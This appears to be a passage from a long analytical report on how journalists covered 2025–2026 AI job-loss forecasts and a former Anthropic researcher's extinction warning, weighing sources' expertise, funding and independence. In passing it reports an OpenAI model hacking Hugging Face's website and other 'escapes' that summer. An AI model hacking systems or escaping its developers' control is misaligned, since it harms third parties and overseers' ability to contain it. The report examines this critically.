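Rivals disputed the forecast within weeks. Jensen Huang said in Paris that June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said his company had seen no evidence that employers were replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Lightcap and Amodei could both have been right, since Amodei's forecast was about the future.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, made a larger claim that summer, saying AI would replace "literally half" of white-collar jobs, which would include senior staff. Fortune (2025) reported that, a week after Amodei's interview, two Anthropic researchers warned of a "pretty terrible decade" for humans if AI automated office work while robotics lagged behind. In October, Axios repeated Amodei's and Farley's forecasts and added that almost every company planned to slow hiring in the short term. It based this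 on what chief executives had told its reporters in private, which readers could not check.

### The essays of February 2026

On February 10, 2026, Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". The next day, *Fortune* published a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). In it, he compared the moment to February 2020, when few people expected the pandemic to change their lives. He wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to finished software. He argued that lawyers, accountants and other office workers would soon have the same experience, because "nothing that can be done on a computer is safe in the medium term".

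Software is an unusually favorable case, though. By Shumer's account, the AI opened the app, clicked through it and fixed what did not work. It has no equally quick way to check whether legal advice is sound. Shumer also told readers that Amodei had predicted AI "will eliminate" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, although Axios had reported that it "could". Much of the essay was practical advice, such as saving money and spending an hour a day experimenting with AI.

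Shumer's post had more than 75 million views by February 12, according to om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), which doubted that many people had read all of it. The count has the same weaknesses as the count for Coxon's post, but it suggests that a job-loss warning reached a mass audience seven months before the extinction warning. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post "weaponized hype" and objected that Shumer gave no data. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agreed that AI could do long, complex tasks quickly but called the post's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Shumer said he had not been trying to scare people, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026).

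Twelve days after Shumer's post, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% from its peak. In the story, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which allows them to lay off more. A company that once spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Because its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, a weak economy gives it no reason to stop replacing workers with AI. The laid-off workers spend less, other companies lose sales and cut staff, and eventually even borrowers with excellent credit struggle to pay their mortgages.

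Citrini called its piece "a scenario, not a prediction" at the start. At the end, it reminded readers that it was still February 2026 and said that some of the events would certainly not happen. In between, it attributed invented headlines with future dates to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*. Anyone who saw one in a screenshot could have mistaken it for news.

Stocks fell on Monday, February 23, the day after Citrini published its report, and news outlets disagreed about the cause. Newser's *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs* (2026) led with trade policy and mentioned AI second. TheStreet Pro called Citrini's report the main reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

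Bloomberg's cautious version fits the prices best. The S&P 500 lost 1%, but DoorDash and American Express, both harmed in Citrini's story, each lost more than 6.5%, according to The Edge Singapore. New tariffs would not obviously hurt a food delivery app and a card company so much more than other businesses. IBM's 13% fall had a different trigger, Anthropic's statement that its coding tool could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. Investors were already nervous. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 had dropped 1.6% on February 12 as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm.

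The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the firm's strategist Frank Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. He also argued that the spiral would limit itself, because replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing, and employers would stop once a machine cost more than a person. He added that cheaper production lowers prices and that the owners of AI companies spend or invest their profits, so demand would collapse only if that money stopped circulating.

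Flight argues convincingly against a collapse of the whole economy but less convincingly against lasting harm to workers. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised the possibility of a repeat of the "Engels' pause", a period in industrial Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Lichtenberg debunked Citrini's scenario but presented it as a claim about the present, writing that Citrini "insists" software and consulting jobs "are currently collapsing". Citrini had imagined that collapse and wrote in its closing lines that the downward spiral had not begun. *Fortune*'s most popular stories that week included one in which the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang warned that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within 18 months, and another in which Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase said that society should start preparing for AI to displace workers.

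### How layoffs come to be blamed on AI

Reporters can rarely find out independently why a company is cutting jobs, so they usually begin with the company's own explanation. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, cited AI when the company announced in April 2026 that it would lay off about 1,000 people, 16% of its staff, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon blamed bureaucracy for 14,000 job cuts, ITPro reported.

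Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts these announcements every month by the reason the employer gave. It has counted AI separately since 2023. The firm attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times October's figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's report. It attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the year through November, or 21% of all announced cuts.

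The tally counts planned cuts, and one large plan can dominate a month. Blumenfeld (2026) noted in *Challenger Report* that consumer products companies led November's cuts with 16,807 and that Procter & Gamble intended to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had the most cuts of any state, so the company's plan probably made up much of the month's total. People who read that AI took about 21,000 jobs in November would not guess that many of those workers might keep their jobs for years.

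Coverage also depends on which figures reporters choose to compare. Cuts attributed to AI rose 160% in the first 11 months of 2026, while total announced cuts fell 41%, and a reporter could truthfully lead with either. Tom's Hardware questioned a claim that AI-driven layoffs had increased by 1,100% in 2025. An increase that large is easy to reach from a small base, and AI accounted for only 4.5% of that year's announced cuts, against 21% for market and economic conditions, according to NewsNation. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 cuts blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. The new jobs outnumber the cuts, but laid-off workers such as copywriters cannot easily move into trades such as electrical work.

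Critics say employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". In January 2026, the research firm Oxford Economics suspected that some companies wanted "to dress up layoffs as a good news story" by crediting new technology instead of admitting they had hired too many people, according to Fortune (2026). Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reported that economists doubted employers' explanations, which attributed more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025 to AI but fewer than 8,000 to tariffs. Altman agreed that some companies were blaming AI for unrelated layoffs, but expected AI's real effect on jobs to become noticeable within a few years.

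If companies cited AI to please investors, it often failed. A *Financial Times* analysis described by The Irish Times (2026) found that share prices rose the day after fewer than half of job cut announcements. Companies that cited AI then did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index over 30 trading days. Managers may have expected a better reception, so these results don't show that their explanations were honest. Employers may also have reasons not to mention AI, so the tally could miss some cuts caused by AI as well as include some falsely attributed to it.

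Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* describes a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI's efficiencies, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. This suggests that AI layoffs can't simply be sorted into real and fake, since workers laid off in anticipation of AI lose their jobs partly because of what their employers believe about it. If forecasts like Amodei's helped form that belief, they may have caused some of the layoffs that reporters later cited as evidence for those forecasts. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast called for checking whether the employer can name the work that AI will change.

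### What studies of the coverage measured

News about AI has been less uniformly grim than the essays of February 2026 might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 42,853 English-language articles that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. An AI model picked out 32,439 that described an effect of AI, and about half of those mentioned at least one harm. Of six categories of harm, broad harms to society came up most often and existential risks ranked fifth. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so the sample may underrepresent major newspapers. The sample also ends seven months before Amodei's forecast, and the six categories do not separate unemployment from other harms.

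The best-known evidence on whom reporters quote about AI comes from Britain. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that nearly 60% of articles about AI in British outlets concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. It did not count how many stories about AI and jobs quoted an economist or an affected worker. The Axios article that began the 2025 debate quoted Amodei, Altman, Zuckerberg, Steve Bannon and a LinkedIn executive, but no economist or affected worker. Citrini's essay describes a fictional product manager who loses her job and whose income falls from $180,000 to $45,000 when she starts driving for Uber.

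Quoting an optimist may not balance a frightening forecast. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Kurtz (2025) discussed a *New York Times* column that quoted both the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who had lost sleep over the risk of extinction, and Meta's AI chief, who foresaw prosperity. Kurtz guessed that readers would remember "the guy who can't sleep", and an experiment could test that guess.

### Attempts to calm the fear

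By the spring of 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an Anthropic event with Dimon on May 5, he cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Amodei reasoned that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. Whether they keep their jobs then depends on demand. If customers buy ten times as much, every worker is still needed, but if they buy only four times as much, employers need just 40% of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out that customers and workers need time to adjust, and that Amodei had said in the same conversation that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. In June Amodei was more pessimistic again, saying that lasting job loss might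 be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

Other industry leaders also offered reassurance. Altman played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse", Huang said chief executives were using AI as an easy excuse for layoffs, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted a labor shortage. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* judged these efforts not very effective because Pew found that more people expected job losses than in 2024. But Pew conducted its survey in June 2026, so the results could not reflect anything these leaders said later.

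The most detailed challenge to Amodei's forecast came from his own company. According to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Peter McCrory, who holds that position, wrote in July that AI had caused no significant harm to the American labor market so far. He found that unemployment had not worsened, relative to other workers, among people whose work included many tasks that Claude could automate, and he did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. He acknowledged that hiring had weakened for young people in the most exposed occupations, the group Amodei had been most worried about. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so the 4% unemployment rate for November 2026, reported in Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), is evidence against only the earliest dates he gave.

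## How journalists judged the people giving the warnings

Reporters who tried to check these warnings had few suitable people to ask. Only people inside the frontier labs have worked with unreleased models, and many of them own, or expect to own, shares in their employer. Many also belong to a small intellectual circle that was discussing extinction years before ChatGPT. An employee who quits may have less money at stake but may want attention. A professor with no shares and no friends in the industry may never have seen those models.

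In September 2026, journalists and their critics argued mainly about what the insiders knew, what they stood to gain, whether those who agreed had reached their views independently, how good their earlier predictions were, and whether experts outside the companies shared the worry. An insider can do well on some of these points and badly on others, and evidence that an insider is honest does little to show that the warning is correct.

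### What Coxon and Hubinger were in a position to know

The commentator Doyle thought people should take the warnings seriously because many came from researchers who had built frontier systems. He described Jacob Coxon as having worked "at the coalface". Coxon had spent three years in the field, including about four months at Anthropic and a longer period at OpenAI. Readers could form very different impressions of him depending on which of these facts they saw.

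*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported both Coxon's three years of research and the four months. The Associated Press story (Huamani, 2026) referred to "three years doing research at both" companies, which a reader could take to mean three years at each. Forlini's *Fortune* commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), quoted Coxon on the three years but left out the four months. The technology journalist Karl Bode stressed the four months and joked that this was barely enough time to learn the lunch menu.

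The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, complained that *The Wall Street Journal* did not mention how new Coxon was to Anthropic until the tenth paragraph of its exclusive. The complaint was fair because the headline called him an "Anthropic Researcher". But The Daily Wire also called him "entry-level", which was odd because it said he had spent about three years at OpenAI.

Four months is a short time to judge how responsibly a company behaves, but it is long enough to hear what colleagues say in private. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks soon publicly backed Coxon's account of what colleagues said. Because he worked in pretraining, he saw up close how quickly models were improving, but he saw less of the safeguards that other teams build. No job at either company could have shown him what superintelligence would do, because nobody had built it.

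Hubinger was better placed, because he leads alignment science at Anthropic. When he wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence, he was describing his own field. His estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was a forecast and much harder to check. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the British science writer Philip Ball (2026) complained that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at that number. The figure looked "plucked out of thin air", he wrote, "which is not how probabilities work".

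Ball's second point goes too far. Forecasters often give probabilities for events that have never happened, and anyone can test them by checking whether events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. But this test requires many forecasts, and Hubinger's post gave only one. A reporter could still have asked Hubinger which steps toward extinction he thought most likely and what evidence would make him lower his estimate.

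Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The Daily Wire quoted this important qualification while attacking him, but Forlini, who was more sympathetic, left it out. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, introduced Hubinger only as "another 29-year-old Anthropic researcher", without giving his position. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) attributed to three Anthropic researchers a warning that AI could kill everyone before the decade ended, although Hubinger's estimate ran to 2036.

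The word "whistleblower" was also a problem, because it suggests that someone has exposed hidden wrongdoing. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails or specific examples of executives ignoring a warning sign. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Lorenz argued that without such details, the post would produce more anxiety and bad policy.

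Krietzberg described the post accurately, but Coxon's main accusation did not depend on a secret. He said that the companies were racing to build something they did not know how to control, and Hubinger had confirmed that they did not know how. Coxon also wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", so Forlini was wrong to say that he suggested no new legislation. She did think his vagueness could help, because other employees might find it easier to speak up if they did not have to bring proof.

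Coxon was least convincing when interviewers asked how people would die. According to Ball, when CNN asked him this, he cited the recent incident in which an OpenAI model hacked the website of another company, Hugging Face. Ball remarked that he could have made up that story himself, with no inside knowledge. The Daily Wire raised a similar objection, adding that the computers running nuclear plants are physically separate from the internet. Longer arguments for how a superintelligent system might defeat such barriers are available in published books. If the argument needs no inside information, having worked at Anthropic gives Coxon no special authority on it.

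### Money, marketing and attention

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* explained that Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough to keep his shares. Forlini wrote that he "gave up" his shares and was putting his money where his mouth was. Both descriptions fit the facts, though Forlini's makes him sound more heroic. Neither covers his OpenAI stock, and the Daily Wire noted that the public did not know how much he held. He told Axios only that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, and a reporter could have settled the matter by asking him about OpenAI.

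Hubinger still worked for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, so there was a stronger suspicion that he was advertising its product. Critics had made the same charge in 2023. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) described the view that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. Undark, a science magazine, called doomsaying "great marketing," reasoning that a technology able to end human existence must also be able to transform a business, so customers would fear being left behind.

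The Daily Wire had a more elaborate theory based on regulatory capture, in which a company gains control of the rules for its industry. OpenAI had just released a model that it said outperformed Anthropic's. In this theory, a company falling behind could frighten the public, present itself as the only one that cared about safety, and then help write rules its competitors could not meet. Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would be an obvious target.

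Hubinger's words do not support the marketing theory. He wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, and a company trying to attract investors would be unlikely to choose that message weeks before a stock market listing. The theory also implies that other companies profiting from AI should be warning of extinction, yet Jensen Huang of Nvidia puts the chance at zero. The fear at Anthropic was not new, either. In a 2023 passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose compared his visit there to reviewing a fashionable restaurant where the kitchen staff only wanted to discuss food poisoning. Anthropic's employees did know they were talking to a reporter. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers softened their language in the press and expressed more fear in private. The marketing theory would predict the opposite,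 but outsiders cannot check the claim.

Regulatory capture is more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. A company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that hurt its rivals. Reporters can investigate this without knowing what anyone really believes, by checking which companies could afford to comply with each proposed rule.

Coxon was probably sincere, and the best evidence is that he spoke against his own financial interest. Ball, who has little patience with the warnings, thought Coxon and Hubinger were both acting in good faith. But sincerity doesn't make either of them a good judge of the danger, and Coxon did gain publicity. He was unknown on Tuesday and had appeared on Fox News and CNN by Thursday.

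Bode tried to judge Coxon's reliability by his other opinions. On Fox, Coxon said that President Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China and agreed with Trump that people had exaggerated global warming "doomsday scenarios". Bode thought these remarks showed that Coxon might not be "a reliable narrator" and complained that no reporter had asked how he voted. Coxon's vote is almost irrelevant to his reliability, but the climate remark is somewhat relevant because it concerns how he weighs scientific evidence about another danger.

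News outlets had their own reasons to favor frightening sources. *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, written for Freethink by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, gives examples. In 2023 a writer for *The Guardian* reported that its article on the worst that AI could do drew five times as many readers as its companion piece on the best. An essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. An editor who checks such figures has a motive to put Hubinger's 10% in the headline and his reassurance about present models lower in the article, even if nobody at the company is trying to sell anything.

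### Whether the people who agreed were independent

Agreement among several insiders is much stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose a reader thinks a danger is 5% likely to be real, and each expert is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. Warnings from three experts who judged independently should raise the reader's estimate to about 30%. If all three took their view from the same book, they count as one expert, and the estimate should rise only to about 10%.

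Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at Anthropic. Many people in AI safety also share ties to two overlapping movements, and Weiss-Blatt argued that reporters should tell readers about them. The rationality movement grew up around the web forum LessWrong and writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have long regarded advanced AI as a threat to humanity. Effective altruism asks donors to give wherever their money does the most good, and many of its followers concluded that a large share should go to preventing extinction, even if the risk is small. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasted in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which supports the critics' point.

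The movement has its own meeting places and celebrities. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in the San Francisco Bay Area on how to spread the message about extinction. The crowd hooted as Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic engineer, came onstage on inline skates. People who socialize and work together can persuade one another without new evidence, but they can also become friends because they had already noticed the same danger. The existence of a subculture therefore does not show whether the friendships or the concern came first.

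Parker Thayer, a researcher quoted by The Daily Wire, examined who first shared Coxon's post. Officers of three organizations that favor restrictions on AI shared it within 15 minutes. Thayer traced funding for each organization, or for an affiliated group, to a fund that advises Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, including more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project since 2024. These findings are good evidence that the first endorsements were not independent of one another. The Daily Wire took them as evidence that Coxon had coordinated his announcement with people who had a financial interest in Anthropic. Coxon denied this when Fox's Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with anyone. The timing is weak evidence of such coordination, because people who work on AI policy all day would notice such a post quickly regardless of who funded them.

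### Josh Marshall's search for a reliable narrator

Josh Marshall, founder and editor of the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, spent about a month publicly trying to decide whom to believe. Around September 10, in the site's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he recommended a post by Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had criticized Matt Shumer's essay in February. Soon afterward, in the site's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, Marshall remarked that articles about the threat were now appearing in large numbers.

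By October he was interested in the people behind the warnings. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he coined the term "REL nexus" for rationalists, effective altruists and long-termists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. He observed that these people were everywhere among both the developers of AI and those sounding the alarm about it. A company's safety critics and its engineers might therefore look like independent sources even though their ideas had a common origin.

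A friend replied that a danger can be real even if the people describing it are strange, and sent Marshall a recent report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long-standing ties to the American government. The report looked like the independent authority he needed. In *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, published by Talking Points Memo on October 8, Marshall called the report's main recommendations sensible. They were that developers should make sure new systems are safe before building them or releasing them widely, and that public institutions should take part in the decisions.

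Then he looked at the footnotes, which led "overwhelmingly" to the people he had written about two days earlier, among them Yudkowsky and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and to institutes formed around their work. He called this a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem". He distrusted these writers' values and found their thinking sloppy, but he did not know who was reliable, and admitted that this left his own analysis very incomplete.

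Marshall had a good reason not to count RAND as a second opinion. If RAND took its assumptions about extinction from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, its reputation adds little to their arguments. But he gave no count of the citations, and some overlap is hard to avoid because a few people wrote most of the field's early literature, which even a skeptical report would have to cite. A better check would be to remove every claim that rests only on Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work and see how much of the report's argument remains. Claims about the summer's hacking incidents, for example, do not depend on philosophical assumptions.

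Marshall came close to doing this himself. He accepted RAND's recommendations because governments already control munitions, nuclear power and some kinds of cryptography, and because senior people in the AI industry had told him they were making decisions that belonged to the public. Neither reason depends on an estimate of the chance of extinction. His search suggests that a reporter who cannot find a trustworthy forecaster may still be able to judge a policy. He was less strict with Marcus than with the people in the "REL nexus", though Marcus has a reputation as a skeptic to protect, just as they have reputations as prophets.

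### Past predictions and outside experts

Coxon had almost no public record of predictions to check. The Daily Wire reported that his X account was nearly unused before his resignation. According to the subheading of Ball's column, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable. One of Ball's examples is Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. The forecast is optimistic, and drug developers may well find it absurd, but it has not yet failed because the decade is not over.

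Insiders can cite the summer's escapes as examples of what they had warned about. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, gave a more ordinary explanation of the Hugging Face incident. She said OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet and could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention. On this account, the problem was the company's poor security, and saying the model had "gone rogue" shifts the blame to a machine. Mitchell's explanation weakens the incident as evidence that AI is beyond human control, but it gives some support to Coxon's other complaint, that the companies were being careless.

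Several scientists who don't work at frontier labs share the insiders' fear. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton agreed that the danger was real. Their support makes it hard to dismiss the worry as peculiar to one company or to employees in their twenties.

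A famous supporter can also discourage further questions. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a person would have to be a "moron" not to listen to such warnings from experts like Hinton. Ball objected that viewers don't hear how many cognitive scientists despair of Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness. A Nobel Prize shows that someone did excellent work on a particular problem, but it is weaker evidence that he can predict how companies, governments and future machines will behave.

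Some of the people reporters quoted as outsiders had connections too. Constantin reported that Paul Christiano, who wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, had been head of safety at a federal center for AI standards. Christiano had also just joined OpenAI's board. Constantin also quoted a Pentagon official who dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", but the Pentagon uses AI and wants more of it. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, had no such stake. She said the posts had spread because they tap into primal fears, but this has no bearing on whether they were true.

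Experts had disagreed in the same way in 2023, when John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told Columbia Journalism Review that scientists and policy experts differed greatly about whether machine superintelligence would ever exist and, if so, when. His interviewer asked whether AI developers who raised the alarm were so different from the Manhattan Project veterans who had founded the *Bulletin* in 1945. Mecklin did not think the comparison exposed any inconsistency in his magazine, which had always published conflicting views. One large difference between the two groups, though, is that the bomb had already destroyed two cities when the nuclear scientists founded their magazine, so no one had to rely on their word for what it could do.

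Some critics misstated the claim they were attacking. Bode wrote that Coxon believed software could soon "gain full human-level awareness", and later that Coxon's main concern was that software had already become sentient. Coxon's post was about self-improving superintelligence, and a machine could outwit people without being aware of anything, so Bode was refuting a weaker claim. He did agree with the insiders that the new speed and scale of automated hacking were frightening, and he called people's alarm about it "broadly authentic". Reporters could have given that agreement more attention, since people with opposite views of extinction seldom concede anything to each other.

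### The charge that extinction crowds out other harms

Many critics cared less about the insiders' honesty than about what their warnings pushed out of the news. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) wrote for The Intercept that speculating about what billionaires believed would be a waste of time. Whatever they believed, she argued, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already causes. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers was growing across party lines and New York was restricting AI in classrooms. She added that the people who profit from AI would probably also profit from spending on AI safety.

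One strength of Lennard's argument is that it holds even if every insider is sincere. Her point about timing is weaker, because most Americans had opposed local data centers since the spring, and a warning in any month since then would have looked equally suspicious. Her explanation also fits chief executives better than it fits Coxon, who had just attacked two of their companies. Even if a warning is convenient for a company, it may still be true.

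Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to hold off regulation by asking for more research. He argued that AI companies pursue the same end by the opposite method, flooding the debate with future risks. If that was the plan in September 2026, it backfired, since 2 governors, 7 senators and 13 representatives answered Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI, according to one count reported by The Daily Wire. Bode predicted, however, that no regulation in the public interest would follow.

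In 2023, the linguist Emily Bender compared the AI industry to a *Scooby-Doo* villain who shouts about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and biased systems. Ball listed fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes among the dangers that need laws now. He cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who says that claims about extinction may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Bode complained that the September coverage left out the words "corruption" and "deregulation". He thought reporters preferred a story about killer software because it did not require them to challenge the wealthy.

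These critics make two claims, and the evidence for each is incomplete. The first is that news coverage of extinction displaced coverage of present harms. Existential risks ranked low in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, which suggests that this was not generally true before the September episode. It may well have been true in the week after Coxon's post, but a reporter assigned to Coxon might otherwise have covered the midterm elections rather than AI fraud. The second claim is that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms, which only experiments can test.

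### Earlier studies of AI coverage

Researchers were studying whom journalists rely on for AI stories well before these arguments. The 2018 British study is still among the clearest, but it found that the press gave most of its space to the industry's own news, which supports a different criticism from Bode and Ball's.

After the release of ChatGPT, researchers looked more at tone. According to Freethink, Columbia University's *How the Media Is Covering ChatGPT*, from May 2023, found that early stories about generative AI, which produces text and images, went to utopian and dystopian extremes. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies communication at Northwestern University, called this the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. Weiss-Blatt also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that just 13% were about positive uses of AI. She thinks the dystopian stories far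 outweighed the utopian ones. This does not follow from the 13% figure alone, because some of the other 87% could have been neutral reports about companies or products.

Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is warning that AI is getting out of control, what ideas shaped the warning, and who pays for that person's work. She asks them to place each claim in the network that produced it, not to denounce every one. A reporter who asked the first and last questions would quickly have found Coxon's four months at Anthropic and Hubinger's continuing stake in the company. But she directs all three questions at one side, though they also apply to a chipmaker who says there is nothing to fear. She writes that optimists "build" while "doomsayers" try to stop them by any means necessary, which is unfair to a group that includes many of the builders.

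Critics of the warnings had earlier complained about a lack of evidence. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* objected that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter consisted of rhetorical questions and gave no evidence that large language models posed an unprecedented risk. Asking for evidence was reasonable then and remained so in 2026, when there was more of it to discuss. A researcher could check how well reporters met this demand by recording whether each major story about Coxon from September 2026 mentioned his time at Anthropic, reported Hubinger's view of present models, and included a comment from a scientist with no connection to the labs.

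### The dispute over Tarbell reporters

In late 2025, journalists' own funding came into question. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI complained privately to the network that the reporter's pay came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Semafor revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). Tarbell is a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms for several months to write about AI. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the NBC story, according to *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025). Tarbell had also supported reporting at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*.

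This was a conflict of interest, since an organization in the story was helping to pay its writer. That didn't make the story false, and by Tani's account, OpenAI objected to the source of the money, not to the reporting. Readers would still want to know about the funding before deciding how much to trust the writer's choice of subject and of people to quote.

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article from June 2026, took its title from Tarbell's average grant per story. Some grants reached $20,000. Much of Tarbell's money came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. Tarbell replied to such criticism by citing its rules, under which donors have no involvement in the journalism, a panel of judges scores the applications, Tarbell's staff do not see a story before publication, and each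 funded story carries a note saying who paid.

The Dossier answered that an organization does not need to edit stories if it can choose which ones to pay for, and noted that Tarbell's own staff decide when the judges disagree. This is a strong objection, because rules against interference protect reporters who already have grants but don't help those whose skeptical proposals were never funded. The article is less fair about disclosure. It claims that readers have "no way of knowing" about the money, even though it opens by mocking the line at the end of stories that names Tarbell.

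In early 2025, a Tarbell employee set out the reasons for funding such work in a personal post, *The Case for Journalism on AI*. A colleague estimated that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full time. The fellowship offered a $50,000 stipend and a nine-month placement. The employee insisted that good journalism starts with questions, not with a conclusion to promote, but also listed many outlets' treatment of talk of human-level AI as marketing hype among the field's failings. A commenter called it a "huge mistake" to make support for journalists depend on such views. The employee conceded that this was fair and that the charge of hype was "not baseless".

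AI companies also fund journalism. On September 8, 2026, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI (2026) announced a program of training, tools and partnerships for journalists, beginning with the journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. Readers who worry that money from AI's critics makes reporters too pessimistic have the same reason to worry that OpenAI's money will bias them in the other direction.

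### Whether Americans think the coverage exaggerates

There appears to be no national poll that asked Americans directly whether the news exaggerates the dangers of AI. Polls about worry don't measure this, because someone who said in October that AI was developing too fast could also think that television made too much of extinction. Politico has asked whether people think AI leaders mean what they say, but a viewer may find a warning sincere and the coverage of it overblown. A pollster would have to ask separately whether the news exaggerates AI's powers, its benefits and its dangers, because people who say only that the news exaggerates AI could be thinking of either miracle cures or the end of the world.

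## When Americans became more worried about AI

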